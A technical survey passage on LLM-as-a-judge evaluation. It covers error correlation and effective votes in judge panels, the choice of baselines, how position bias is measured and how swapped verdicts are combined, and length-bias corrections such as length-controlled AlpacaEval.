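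Kohli recorded a 1 for each item a judge got wrong and a 0 for each item it got right, then calculated the correlation between the records of each pair of judges. This correlation, φ (phi), is 1 if two judges are wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 if one judge's errors don't help predict the other's. On MNLI, the average over all 36 pairs was 0.391.

The number of effective votes follows from the number of judges, k, and the average correlation:

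n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The formula comes from survey research, where interviewing five members of one household provides less information than interviewing five strangers. If each judge is wrong with probability ε, the average of k votes has a variance of ε(1 − ε)(1 + (k − 1)φ) ÷ k, an expression that also appears in *SLMJury*. The average of n independent votes has a variance of ε(1 − ε) ÷ n, and setting the two variances equal gives n = n_eff.

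Kohli's panel on MNLI has 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128, or about 2.18, effective votes. Five judges with the same correlation would have 1.95, so the last four add little. Adding more judges cannot raise the number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new judges' errors are less correlated.

Effective votes measure independence, not accuracy. Nine judges that guessed at random would have nine effective votes.

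To find out what the correlation costs, Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates but independent errors. The simulation used each judge's typical mistakes at three levels of difficulty, drew nine votes for each item and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, the set of answer pairs with a known better answer:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
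|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On the three datasets with 100 human labels per item, the panel fell 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 points short of the prediction for independent judges.

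Kohli also drew ten of the human labels at random for each item. These draws were independent but amounted to only 5.8 effective votes on MNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, because an ambiguous item makes errors more likely in every draw. Nine effective votes was therefore not a realistic target on these items, but the models were still far below the figures for the human labels.

Some of the shared errors may also come from differences in how models and people use the labels. When all nine judges were wrong on an MNLI item, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. The models may apply this label more broadly than people do. This can't explain the whole result, since the correlation was even higher on RewardBench, where the judges only had to pick the better answer.

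A unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges tend to make the same errors. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 29 of the 319 (9.1%). Kohli would have expected about 0.02% if the judges' errors were independent.

Choosing models from different companies did not make the judges' votes independent. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

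Repeated calls to one model are even less independent. Yang and colleagues estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. By the formula above, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes, and five votes with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 1.3. When Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of these juries as if the votes were independent, the typical error was 8 to 9 percentage points. Accounting for the correlation reduced the error to less than one point.

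Adding many more models does not help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on items from the same three datasets and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They point out that the number depends on what the votes are for. The 32 judges' votes were about as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels when used to estimate how opinion divides on an item, for example 60% "neutral" and 40% "contradiction", and not just which label is most common. The same panels scored 4.2 to 6.5 on a measure of how varied the judges' deviations were, regardless of how large those deviations were. A paper that reports an effective panel size has to name the measure it used.

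Better weights could not make up for the correlation between the judges in Kohli's panel. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges' accuracies were all between 64% and 72%, so their weights were nearly equal, and even the four best judges could not outvote the other five. The weights could only decide ties, which occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes, without human labels. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7% but raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. The AlphaNLI gain was the best result of any stable method, and it closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent votes.

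In the Jury-on-Demand study, fitting a weight for each judge raised the ensemble's correlation with human scores from 0.58 to 0.65. The judges ranged from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a plain average probably gave too much influence to the weak ones.

The most accurate judges do not always form the most accurate panel. Li, Yu and Li tried every possible panel of five and of seven judges from their pool of 32, on the three datasets and a fourth about toxic comments. For all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, some panels were more accurate and had more varied errors than the panel of top-ranked judges. Replacing at most two of the top judges with models ranked 15th to 32nd was enough to raise accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The researchers selected and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

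### The choice of baseline

Verga and colleagues found that a panel outperforms a single judge, and Kohli found that the best single judge matches or outperforms the panel. Most of this conflict disappears once the two studies use the same baseline. Verga and colleagues mainly compared PoLL with GPT-4, which was not a member of the panel. They also published results for each member, which allow two other comparisons. The first three columns show the kappa between the judge's verdicts and human labels on three sets of questions, and the last shows the Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's:

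| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Average member of PoLL | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 | 0.709 |
| Best member of PoLL | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 | 0.730 |
| PoLL | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

On Natural Questions, PoLL's kappa was 0.136 higher than GPT-4's, 0.027 higher than its members' average and 0.014 higher than its best member's. On HotpotQA, its best member did slightly better than the panel. When Verga and colleagues added an instruction not to overthink to GPT-4's prompt, GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which removed almost three quarters of PoLL's lead over it.

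Kohli's results look similar when the baseline is the average member. On MNLI, the panel of nine judges had an accuracy of 72.0%, which was 4.5 points above its members' average of 67.5% but only 0.2 points above the best member. Kohli describes PoLL's baseline as the average individual judge, but PoLL's main comparison was with GPT-4.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also used the average judge as their baseline. They averaged the ratings of three judges that used different models and could also differ in prompt and scale. This reduced the gap between the mean rating and the human mean by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. When all three models used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were 28% and 19%. Adding a second judge gave the largest improvement, and using more than three gave little further improvement.

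On this measure, a panel can't do worse than its average member, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the mean ratings of three judges are 0.3 points too high, 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low. Their average is 0.1 too high, while their individual errors average 0.17 in size, so the panel reduces the error by 40%. Yet two of the three judges would have done just as well alone. The reductions in the study were also small in absolute terms. On a scale of 1 to 7, single judges were off by an average of 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, so averaging three of them reduced these errors by about 0.03 and 0.06 points.

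A panel of judges usually does little or no better than its best member. *SLMJury* tested all ten possible juries of three drawn from its five best judges. The most accurate jury was right on 89.61% of items, and the best single judge, Phi-4, on 89.55%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found no median jury reliably better than the most accurate single judge on any of its datasets. A panel can do clearly worse than its best member if its members differ in quality. In the JudgeMoE study, combining six small judges with equal weights gave an average correlation with human scores of 0.304, compared with 0.341 for the best single judge in each setting. Weights that varied by item raised the panel's correlation to 0.383.

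The appropriate baseline for a panel depends on the decision. For a team that would otherwise pay for one large judge, GPT-4 was the useful baseline, and a panel that only matched it would still have saved money. The panel's best member is a realistic alternative only if the team can identify it, which requires human labels. Kohli identified the best judge on the same items used to test it, which makes it look slightly better than it would on new items.

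The best judge may also differ between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, 6.5 points ahead of the panel, but its accuracy on MNLI was 68.3%, 3.7 points below the panel. When researchers have no labels for their task, a panel protects them against choosing a poor judge.

A panel can also make a comparison between systems fairer without being more accurate overall. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy that each judge assigned to the tested models with their accuracy according to human labels. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the error varied in size and direction across models, with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for PoLL. If one panel member overrates one system and another member overrates a different one, averaging brings the error rates for the two systems closer together. Averaging does not correct a preference that all members share.

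### What a paper has to report

Besides the models, their versions and the treatment of ties and missing verdicts, a reader who wants to compare one paper's ensemble with another needs to know:

- whether the prompt, scale or order of the answers differed between calls;
- whether the judges saw each other's verdicts before voting;
- whether the same judges graded every item, and if not, how the researchers assigned them;
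- whether each judge returned a score, a label or a choice between two answers, and the exact rule for combining these;
- which human labels the researchers used to choose members, weights or thresholds, and whether they tested the ensemble on other items;
- how each member performed alone, and how strongly the members' errors were correlated.

Yang and colleagues recommend always reporting the correlation together with the number of votes. Two papers may both use five judges, but if the average correlation is 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other, their panels have 2.8 and 1.5 effective votes. The estimated correlation also depends on the items, so a figure from an easy benchmark may not hold on a harder one.

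Any comparison with human labels has to use the ensemble's combined verdicts, because the members' individual agreement with people does not determine the ensemble's agreement, as the results for PoLL show. The combination rule can also change the ensemble's sensitivity and specificity. Two papers with the same three judges can therefore report rates as far apart as 67% and 45% for the same answers if one uses a majority vote and the other requires unanimity.

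Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by publishing every judge's verdict on every item, as Li, Yu and Li did for their 32 judges. A reader can then apply another paper's rule to the same verdicts and calculate the correlation directly. Scores are more useful for this than votes, because a reader can convert a 9 for X and a 5 for Y into a vote for X but cannot recover the scores from the vote.

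## Position bias and the handling of swapped answers

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the answers that two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, gave to 80 questions. Vicuna-13B won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second.

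Researchers usually test for position bias with swap-pairs, in which the judge sees the same two answers twice, once in each order. But "position bias" can refer to several measures of the result, and "we swapped positions" to several ways of combining the two verdicts into one.

### The four outcomes of a swap-pair

If the judge can declare a tie, a swap-pair has four possible outcomes. The names below come from *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows how often each outcome occurred when GPT-5-mini compared 1,200 pairs of news summaries, with the original article placed before the summaries in the prompt. A slot is an answer's place in the prompt.

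| Outcome | Verdicts in the two orders | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent winner | Same answer both times | 48.2% |
| Strict preference reversal | Same slot both times, so a different answer each time | 12.8% |
| Tie/preference disagreement | A tie in one order, a winner in the other | 26.4% |
| Stable abstention | A tie in both orders | 12.6% |

Published measures count different rows of this table. The conflict rate of Wang, Li and colleagues includes every pair whose two verdicts differ, so it would be 39.2% here. The flip rate of Zarei and colleagues includes only strict reversals, so it would be 12.8%. Reversals make up 21% of the pairs without a tie in either order. Consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, is 60.8% if two ties count as consistent and 48.2% if they don't.

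When the judge has to pick a winner, only the first two outcomes are possible. The conflict rate then equals the flip rate, and consistency is 100% minus that rate.

The flip rate also limits how accurate a judge can be. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that if one answer is better, a judge that reverses its verdict when the answers are swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other. A judge that reverses on 40% of pairs therefore gets at least 20% of its verdicts wrong across both orders.

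### Flip rate and direction

Signed bias is the share of calls in which the judge picks the first slot minus the share in which it picks the second. Unlike a flip rate, it shows which slot the judge favours.

Suppose a judge that has to pick a winner sees 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 60 pairs. In the other 40, its choice changes with the order, and it picks the first slot twice in 20 pairs and the second slot twice in 20. Each consistent pair adds one choice of each slot, because the winning answer changes slots. The judge therefore picks each slot 100 times in 200 calls, so its signed bias is zero even though its flip rate is 40%.

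The next table shows the same judge with the 40 reversals divided differently:

| | 20 to each slot | 30 to the first, 10 to the second | 40 to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Signed bias | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Distance of first-slot share from one half | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Preference fairness | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

Norman and colleagues use the third row. It is half the size of signed bias and does not show the direction.

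Preference fairness comes from Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*. It runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first slot, to 1, for one that always picks the second. The formula looks more complicated than signed bias. It multiplies the number of second-slot reversals, r, by their share of all reversals, and subtracts the same product for the number of first-slot reversals, p. But this simplifies:

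(r² − p²) ÷ (r + p) = r − p

If the judge has to pick a winner, preference fairness rescaled by the number of pairs equals signed bias with the opposite sign.

Some judges give a degree of preference instead of a single verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much this preference changes when the answers swap places. Judging without a written explanation always reduced the average squared change but sometimes increased the average absolute change. Squaring gives more weight to large changes, so skipping the explanation mainly prevented the most extreme ones.

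A high flip rate can also come from random variation. A judge that chose between the two answers at random would flip on about 50% of pairs and have a signed bias near zero. Shi and colleagues therefore repeated some identical prompts three times before measuring position bias, and concluded that random variation did not explain the bias of capable judges.

The order of the answers can affect a judge's verdicts even when the judge shows little overall preference for either position. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer shown on 17 of 29 questions, which is not significantly more than half. But when Yagubyan tested each question separately, order had a significant effect on 24 of them. The effects favoured different positions on different questions, so they largely cancelled out.

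### What "we swapped positions" can mean

The phrase covers at least five procedures:

- The researchers judge each pair once, in an order drawn at random. Zheng and colleagues consider this suitable for large samples. Neither system benefits from a preferred slot on average, but single verdicts remain biased.
- They judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, as in MT-Bench.
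- They judge each pair in both orders and discard the conflicting pairs.
- They have the judge score both answers in each order, and average each answer's scores. Wang, Li and colleagues call this "balanced position calibration".
- They estimate the effect of order with a statistical model and remove it from the results. *DIAL* (2026), which calls its judges "position-debiased", does this before combining them with human comparisons.

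Averaging scores can produce a winner where the MT-Bench rule gives a tie. Suppose the judge gives X a 9 and Y a 7 when X comes first, and X a 7 and Y an 8 when Y comes first. The two verdicts conflict, but X wins on average, 8 to 7.5.

Wang, Li and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from swapping the order of the answers or just from judging more often. With six judgments per pair, GPT-4's agreement with human labels was 60.9% when all six used the same order and 62.5% when three used each order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. These gains amount to only one to three of the 80 questions.

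A tie rule determines what researchers record when the two verdicts conflict, and it can change a win rate considerably. Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 questions, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. X wins both times on 40 questions, Y wins both times on 20, and the judge picks the same slot twice on the other 40.

| Treatment of the 40 conflicts | X's win rate |
|---|---|
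| Count each as half a win | 60% |
| Discard them | 67% |
| Count only clear wins, out of all 100 questions | 40% |

Judging each pair once in a random order would also give X 60% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 points between random orderings. Averaging the scores could give X anything from 40% to 80%, because each conflict could go to either system. If the researchers always placed X first and the judge favoured the first slot in every conflict, X would win 80%.

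The tie rule can also change a ranking. Suppose a third system, Z, beats Y on 58 questions and loses on 32, with 10 conflicts. If a conflict counts as half a win, Z leads X by 63% to 60%. If the researchers discard conflicts, X leads Z by 67% to 64%. Discarding conflicts helps X more because X has more of them.

Recording conflicts as ties can make a judge look better or worse, depending on the human labels. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues, tested this rule on five judges while comparing nine ways to reduce bias. Agreement with the labels rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench, where people had labelled 24% of the pairs as ties, but fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, the set of deliberately misleading pairs.

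Every LLMBar pair has one better answer, so a tie always counts as an error. On a pair where the judge's verdicts conflict when the answers are swapped, a single call in a random order would be right half the time. GPT-4o's drop of 11.1 points is therefore about what we would expect if its verdicts conflicted on 22% of pairs. If each tie had earned half a point, the expected drop would have been zero.

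The tie rule also hides how often the verdicts conflicted, because it counts conflicts together with ties that the judge declared itself. After swapping, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 33% of pairs with a simple prompt but only 12% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. Soumik attributes this fall to more consistent verdicts, but much of it may come from the judge declaring fewer ties. When the judge saw each pair only once, step-by-step reasoning reduced its ties from 24% to 4%.

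### Position bias in summaries of equal length

Zarei and colleagues studied pairs that are hard to tell apart. Four open-weight models each summarised 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. A program counted the words and sent drafts back until they were close to a tenth of the article's length, so that length would have less influence on the judges. Four judges then compared all six pairs of summaries for each article in both orders. They did this once with the article before the summaries and once with the article after them. At first, the judges had to pick a winner:

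| Judge | Place of the article | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Flip rate | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | −0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | −0.26 |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 0.04 |
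| GPT-5-mini | After | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | −0.32 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 0.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | −0.01 |

The judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight settings. This was the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when it came after. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary in one layout and the second in the other, so a paper that described it as biased towards the first answer would be right about only one of the two prompts.

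Neither layout was better for every judge. Moving the article to the end lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate by 20 points but raised GPT-5-mini's by 21.

With the article last, GPT-OSS-120b flips often but shows almost no signed bias. Random variation probably explains many of these flips. When Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts on 50 of the articles, this judge changed 14.9% of its verdicts, so we would expect a flip rate of about 15% even if order had no effect. GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.6% of its verdicts in the same test, so nearly all of its flips come from the change in order.

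Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they have to choose between answers they can't tell apart in quality. Zheng and colleagues' results support this. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1. The flip rates for the summaries are therefore likely to be higher than they would be for systems that differ clearly in quality.

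In the summary study, however, the pairs on which judges reversed their verdicts were hardly more alike than the others. Their average text similarity was 0.876, compared with 0.868 for consistent pairs. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because nearly all the summaries were similar and two texts with similar wording can still differ in quality.

The verdicts that stayed the same after the swap rarely contradicted one another. Zarei and colleagues examined groups of three summaries of the same article where a judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these groups contained a cycle, in which the judge preferred the first summary to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. But only 117 to 365 of the 800 groups had consistent verdicts for all three pairs, depending on the judge and layout. Discarding conflicting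 verdicts can therefore leave results that look reliable but describe only a small part of the data.

### Adding a tie option and written analysis

Zarei and colleagues next let the judges answer "Equal". This usually reduced strict reversals, but total order disagreement, which also counts pairs judged equal in only one order, rose in six of the eight settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, strict reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of pairs were judged equal in only one order, raising total disagreement to 39.2%.

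Adding a tie option can change a judge's verdicts even when the judge almost never declares a tie. DeepSeek-V3.1 rarely used the option, yet its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8% when the article came first. The new wording made it pick the first slot more often.

In the second remedy, reflection, the judge first wrote a separate analysis of each summary, covering consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It then compared the two summaries on each criterion, using the same two analyses in both orders.

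Together, the tie option and reflection reduced total order disagreement by 44% to 65% in the eight settings. The baseline for these figures was a protocol that also judged each criterion separately but had neither remedy. That baseline was often less consistent than simply asking which summary the judge preferred, as GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rates show:

| Protocol | Article first | Article last |
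|---|---|---|
| Overall preference, no ties allowed | 28.0% | 45.9% |
| Separate criteria, no ties allowed | 73.8% | 82.2% |
| Separate criteria, with tie option and reflection | 36.0% | 36.4% |

With the article last, the reduction is 56% when measured from the second row but only 21% from the first. GPT-4o-mini was less consistent with the remedies than with the simple question when the article came first. The other three judges were more consistent with the remedies in both layouts. The comparison with the simple question is rough because the other two protocols average results over four criteria.

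Much of the reduction in order disagreement came from ties. With both remedies, the judges declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%. A judge that always answered "Equal" would have no order disagreement, but it could not rank anything. Zarei and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of consistent winners alongside order disagreement. They had no human labels, so they could not check whether people would also consider the tied summaries equal.

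They also recommend reporting how often the judge reversed its choice when the summaries were swapped, counting only pairs where it picked a winner in both orders. For GPT-4o-mini this share was 42% to 51% even with both remedies, so its remaining preferences followed the position about as often as the summary. For DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120b it was 7% to 21%.

With both remedies, the median remaining disagreement across settings was 42.7% for informativeness and 4.0% for fluency. Most judges rated nearly all pairs as equally fluent, but comparing informativeness required weighing which facts mattered more.

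### Whether position bias has gone away

In the April 2026 study of nine methods, Soumik called position bias "negligible across all tested models", with signed bias values of at most 0.04. The test used 50 pairs of identical answers, and the judges could declare a tie.

Each of these choices makes a low value more likely. Identical answers are the easiest to recognise as a tie, and a tie counts for neither slot. If a judge picks winners, its choices of the first and second slot cancel each other out. With 50 pairs, a value of 0.04 means the judge picked one slot only two more times than the other.

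The test uses identical answers, so it can't support Soumik's suggestion that better training has reduced position bias since the earlier studies. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that their judges always returned a tie for identical answers, so those judges would also have scored zero on Soumik's test. Yet the same judges had serious position bias when the answers were merely similar: GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of such pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%.

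Soumik distinguishes position bias from position sensitivity, meaning how often a verdict changes with the order, and the study's results on ordinary MT-Bench pairs show that the judges were still sensitive. Norman and colleagues tested the same five models on MT-Bench. The last column doubles their values to match the scale of signed bias, which is exact only if the judge declares no ties:

| Judge | Ties when judged once (Soumik) | Ties after swapping (Soumik) | Size of signed bias (Norman and colleagues) |
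|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 14% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24% | 33% | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 21% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 17% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 13% | 0.25 |

The increase in ties comes from pairs on which the judge gave different verdicts in the two orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no signed bias in either study, but its verdicts conflicted on at least a tenth of Soumik's pairs.

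The identical answers do not fully explain the difference between the studies for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A signed bias of 0.25 requires conflicting verdicts on at least a quarter of the pairs, but Soumik recorded ties on only 13% after swapping. The two studies probably also differed in their prompts or in how they counted ties.

Soumik ran the judges between April and June 2025, so the results do not cover later models. Norman and colleagues tested several from early 2026. On their own scale, where 0 means no preference and 0.5 means always picking the same slot, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.083. They had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all score below 0.05 because these models reason before answering, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

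A low score on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.041 in the same test, but 794 of its 795 strict reversals favoured the second slot in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used the news summaries from SummEval. The direction of the bias can also change. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 questions, but 273 of its 300 strict reversals in *BayesJudge* favoured the second.

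Position can also matter when a judge scores one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when judges score answers against a list of criteria, the order of the criteria affects the scores. GPT-OSS-120b had the lowest average bias of the judges tested, yet its top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases when the researchers balanced the order instead of fixing it.

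A claim that position bias has gone away is informative only if it names the judge, the task, the prompt layout and the measure. Which measure matters depends on how researchers use the verdicts. If they always place one system's answers first, signed bias (an overall preference for one position) directly distorts the win rate. If they judge every pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as half a win, signed bias cancels out, but each reversal pulls the win rate towards 50%. If they use single verdicts to choose training examples for a new model, even a judge with no signed bias can be unsuitable, because when its verdict changes with the order, the order decides which answer the new model learns from.

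## Length, style and self-preference

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to favour an answer for its length rather than its content. Swapping the order of two answers reveals position bias but not length bias, because the longer answer stays longer in either position. Style bias is a tendency to favour an answer for its formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. Self-preference is a tendency to favour answers from the judge's own model or a related one.

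To measure length, style or self-preference bias, researchers first have to decide what a fair verdict would be, because each preference can reflect a real difference in quality. A longer answer may contain more useful information, headings can make instructions easier to follow, and a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are the best. Position bias is different, because an answer's position doesn't affect its quality.

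### What counts as a fair verdict

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, had a model lengthen one of two answers without changing its meaning, then checked whether the judge's verdict changed. By this test, a fair judge keeps its verdict. Soumik, in the April 2026 study of bias mitigation, gave judges two versions of the same content and treated a tie, or an even split of choices, as fair. *Auditing the Judge* defines bias as a departure from human preferences, so a judge that favours long answers as much as people do does not count as biased.

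The standards can give opposite results for the same judge. When Soumik's judges chose between a version with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists) and one in plain prose, GPT-4o chose Markdown 53% of the time. Two human readers chose it 57% of the time. GPT-4o therefore leans slightly towards Markdown compared with an even split, but slightly against it compared with the human readers.

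Human preferences can be a poor standard for LLM judges. *Style Over Substance* (2025), which covers both crowdworkers and LLM judges, found that answers with factual errors were rated above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. A judge that matched such human ratings perfectly would still rate factually incorrect answers too highly.

### Changing the answers, the judge or the results

Researchers use "length control" and "debiasing" for three different kinds of correction.

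Controlling for length can change the result of a comparison. Zarei and colleagues made every model write to a fixed length, which cut the longer summary's share of wins from 74% to 57%. Such a comparison shows which model writes the better summary at that length, but not which model users would prefer if length were unrestricted.

Evaluators can try to reduce bias by changing the judge, usually through its instructions. The MT-Bench prompt includes an instruction to ignore length, and *Style Over Substance* proposes separate ratings for accuracy and other qualities. Separate ratings improved evaluations by LLMs, especially of accuracy, but not those by crowdworkers. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* adds a second model that checks for signs of bias and prompts the judge to revise its verdict. An 8-billion-parameter version of this second model raised accuracy by an average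 of 18.5% across four types of bias and eight judges.

Finally, researchers can adjust the results without changing the answers or the verdicts. They use a regression to estimate how much length or style contributed to the verdicts, then subtract that contribution.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known adjustment of this kind. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions, and at the time it used GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. For each instruction, the judge returned a probability that the tested model's answer was better than the baseline's. The model's win rate was the average of these probabilities.

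Developers could raise this win rate with a one-sentence instruction to the model. GPT-4 Turbo's answers beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to answer "with as much detail as possible", and 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

Dubois and colleagues therefore asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

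log-odds of a win = θ + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + ψ × γ

Here θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, and φ is the effect of length on the model's results. The tanh function keeps the length term between −φ and φ, so the effect levels off as the difference in length grows. The difficulty of the instruction for the baseline is γ, and ψ is how strongly the model's results depend on that difficulty.

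The researchers estimated γ once, using all the models. They then fitted θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so that adding a new model would not change the earlier scores. To get the adjusted win rate, they set the length difference to zero, converted the log-odds for each instruction into a probability and averaged the 805 results.

Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 1, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the instruction term, the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, which gives a raw win rate of 59%. Removing the length term leaves log-odds of −0.4 and an adjusted win rate of 40%, so the model loses to the baseline after the adjustment.

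The leaderboard of March 2024 contained differences of this size:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Snorkel-Mistral, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |

The raw win rate estimates how often the judge prefers a model's answers as users would receive them, while the length-controlled win rate estimates how often it would prefer them if they matched the baseline's length. Snorkel-Mistral leads the older GPT-4 by 19 points in raw win rate, but the two are level once length is controlled. If one paper reported Snorkel-Mistral's raw 34.9% and another reported GPT-4's length-controlled 30.2%, the gap of about 5 points would not measure the difference between the models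 in either rate.

The adjustment greatly reduced the effect of asking for longer or shorter answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranged from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The remaining gap is not necessarily bias, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

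Adjusting a score for length does not necessarily bring it closer to true quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides a win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and is independent of length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which depends on length. In its experiments, length affected the verdicts through information mass. A regression that removes the effect of length may therefore also remove credit for relevant information.

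The estimate is also unreliable for some models. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs examples of each model giving both longer and shorter answers than the baseline. If a model's answers are always longer, its adjusted win rate is an extrapolation, because there are no data on how it performs at equal length. One model in that paper wrote 1,883 characters more per answer than the model it was trained from, and the researchers suspect that this made its length-controlled score inaccurate.

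Developers can also exploit the length adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and produced an adjusted rate of 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ, the regression's length coefficient, reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

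Other formulas also give "length-corrected" win rates. The length-balanced win rate averages a model's win rate on questions where its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate on questions where its answer is shorter. Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 90% of questions and wins 60% of these, but wins only 30% of the others. Its raw win rate is 57% and its length-balanced win rate is 45%. The 10% of questions where its answer is shorter get half the weight, which makes the length-balanced rate less stable. In the truncation test, the length-balanced rate rose by 40.8 points.

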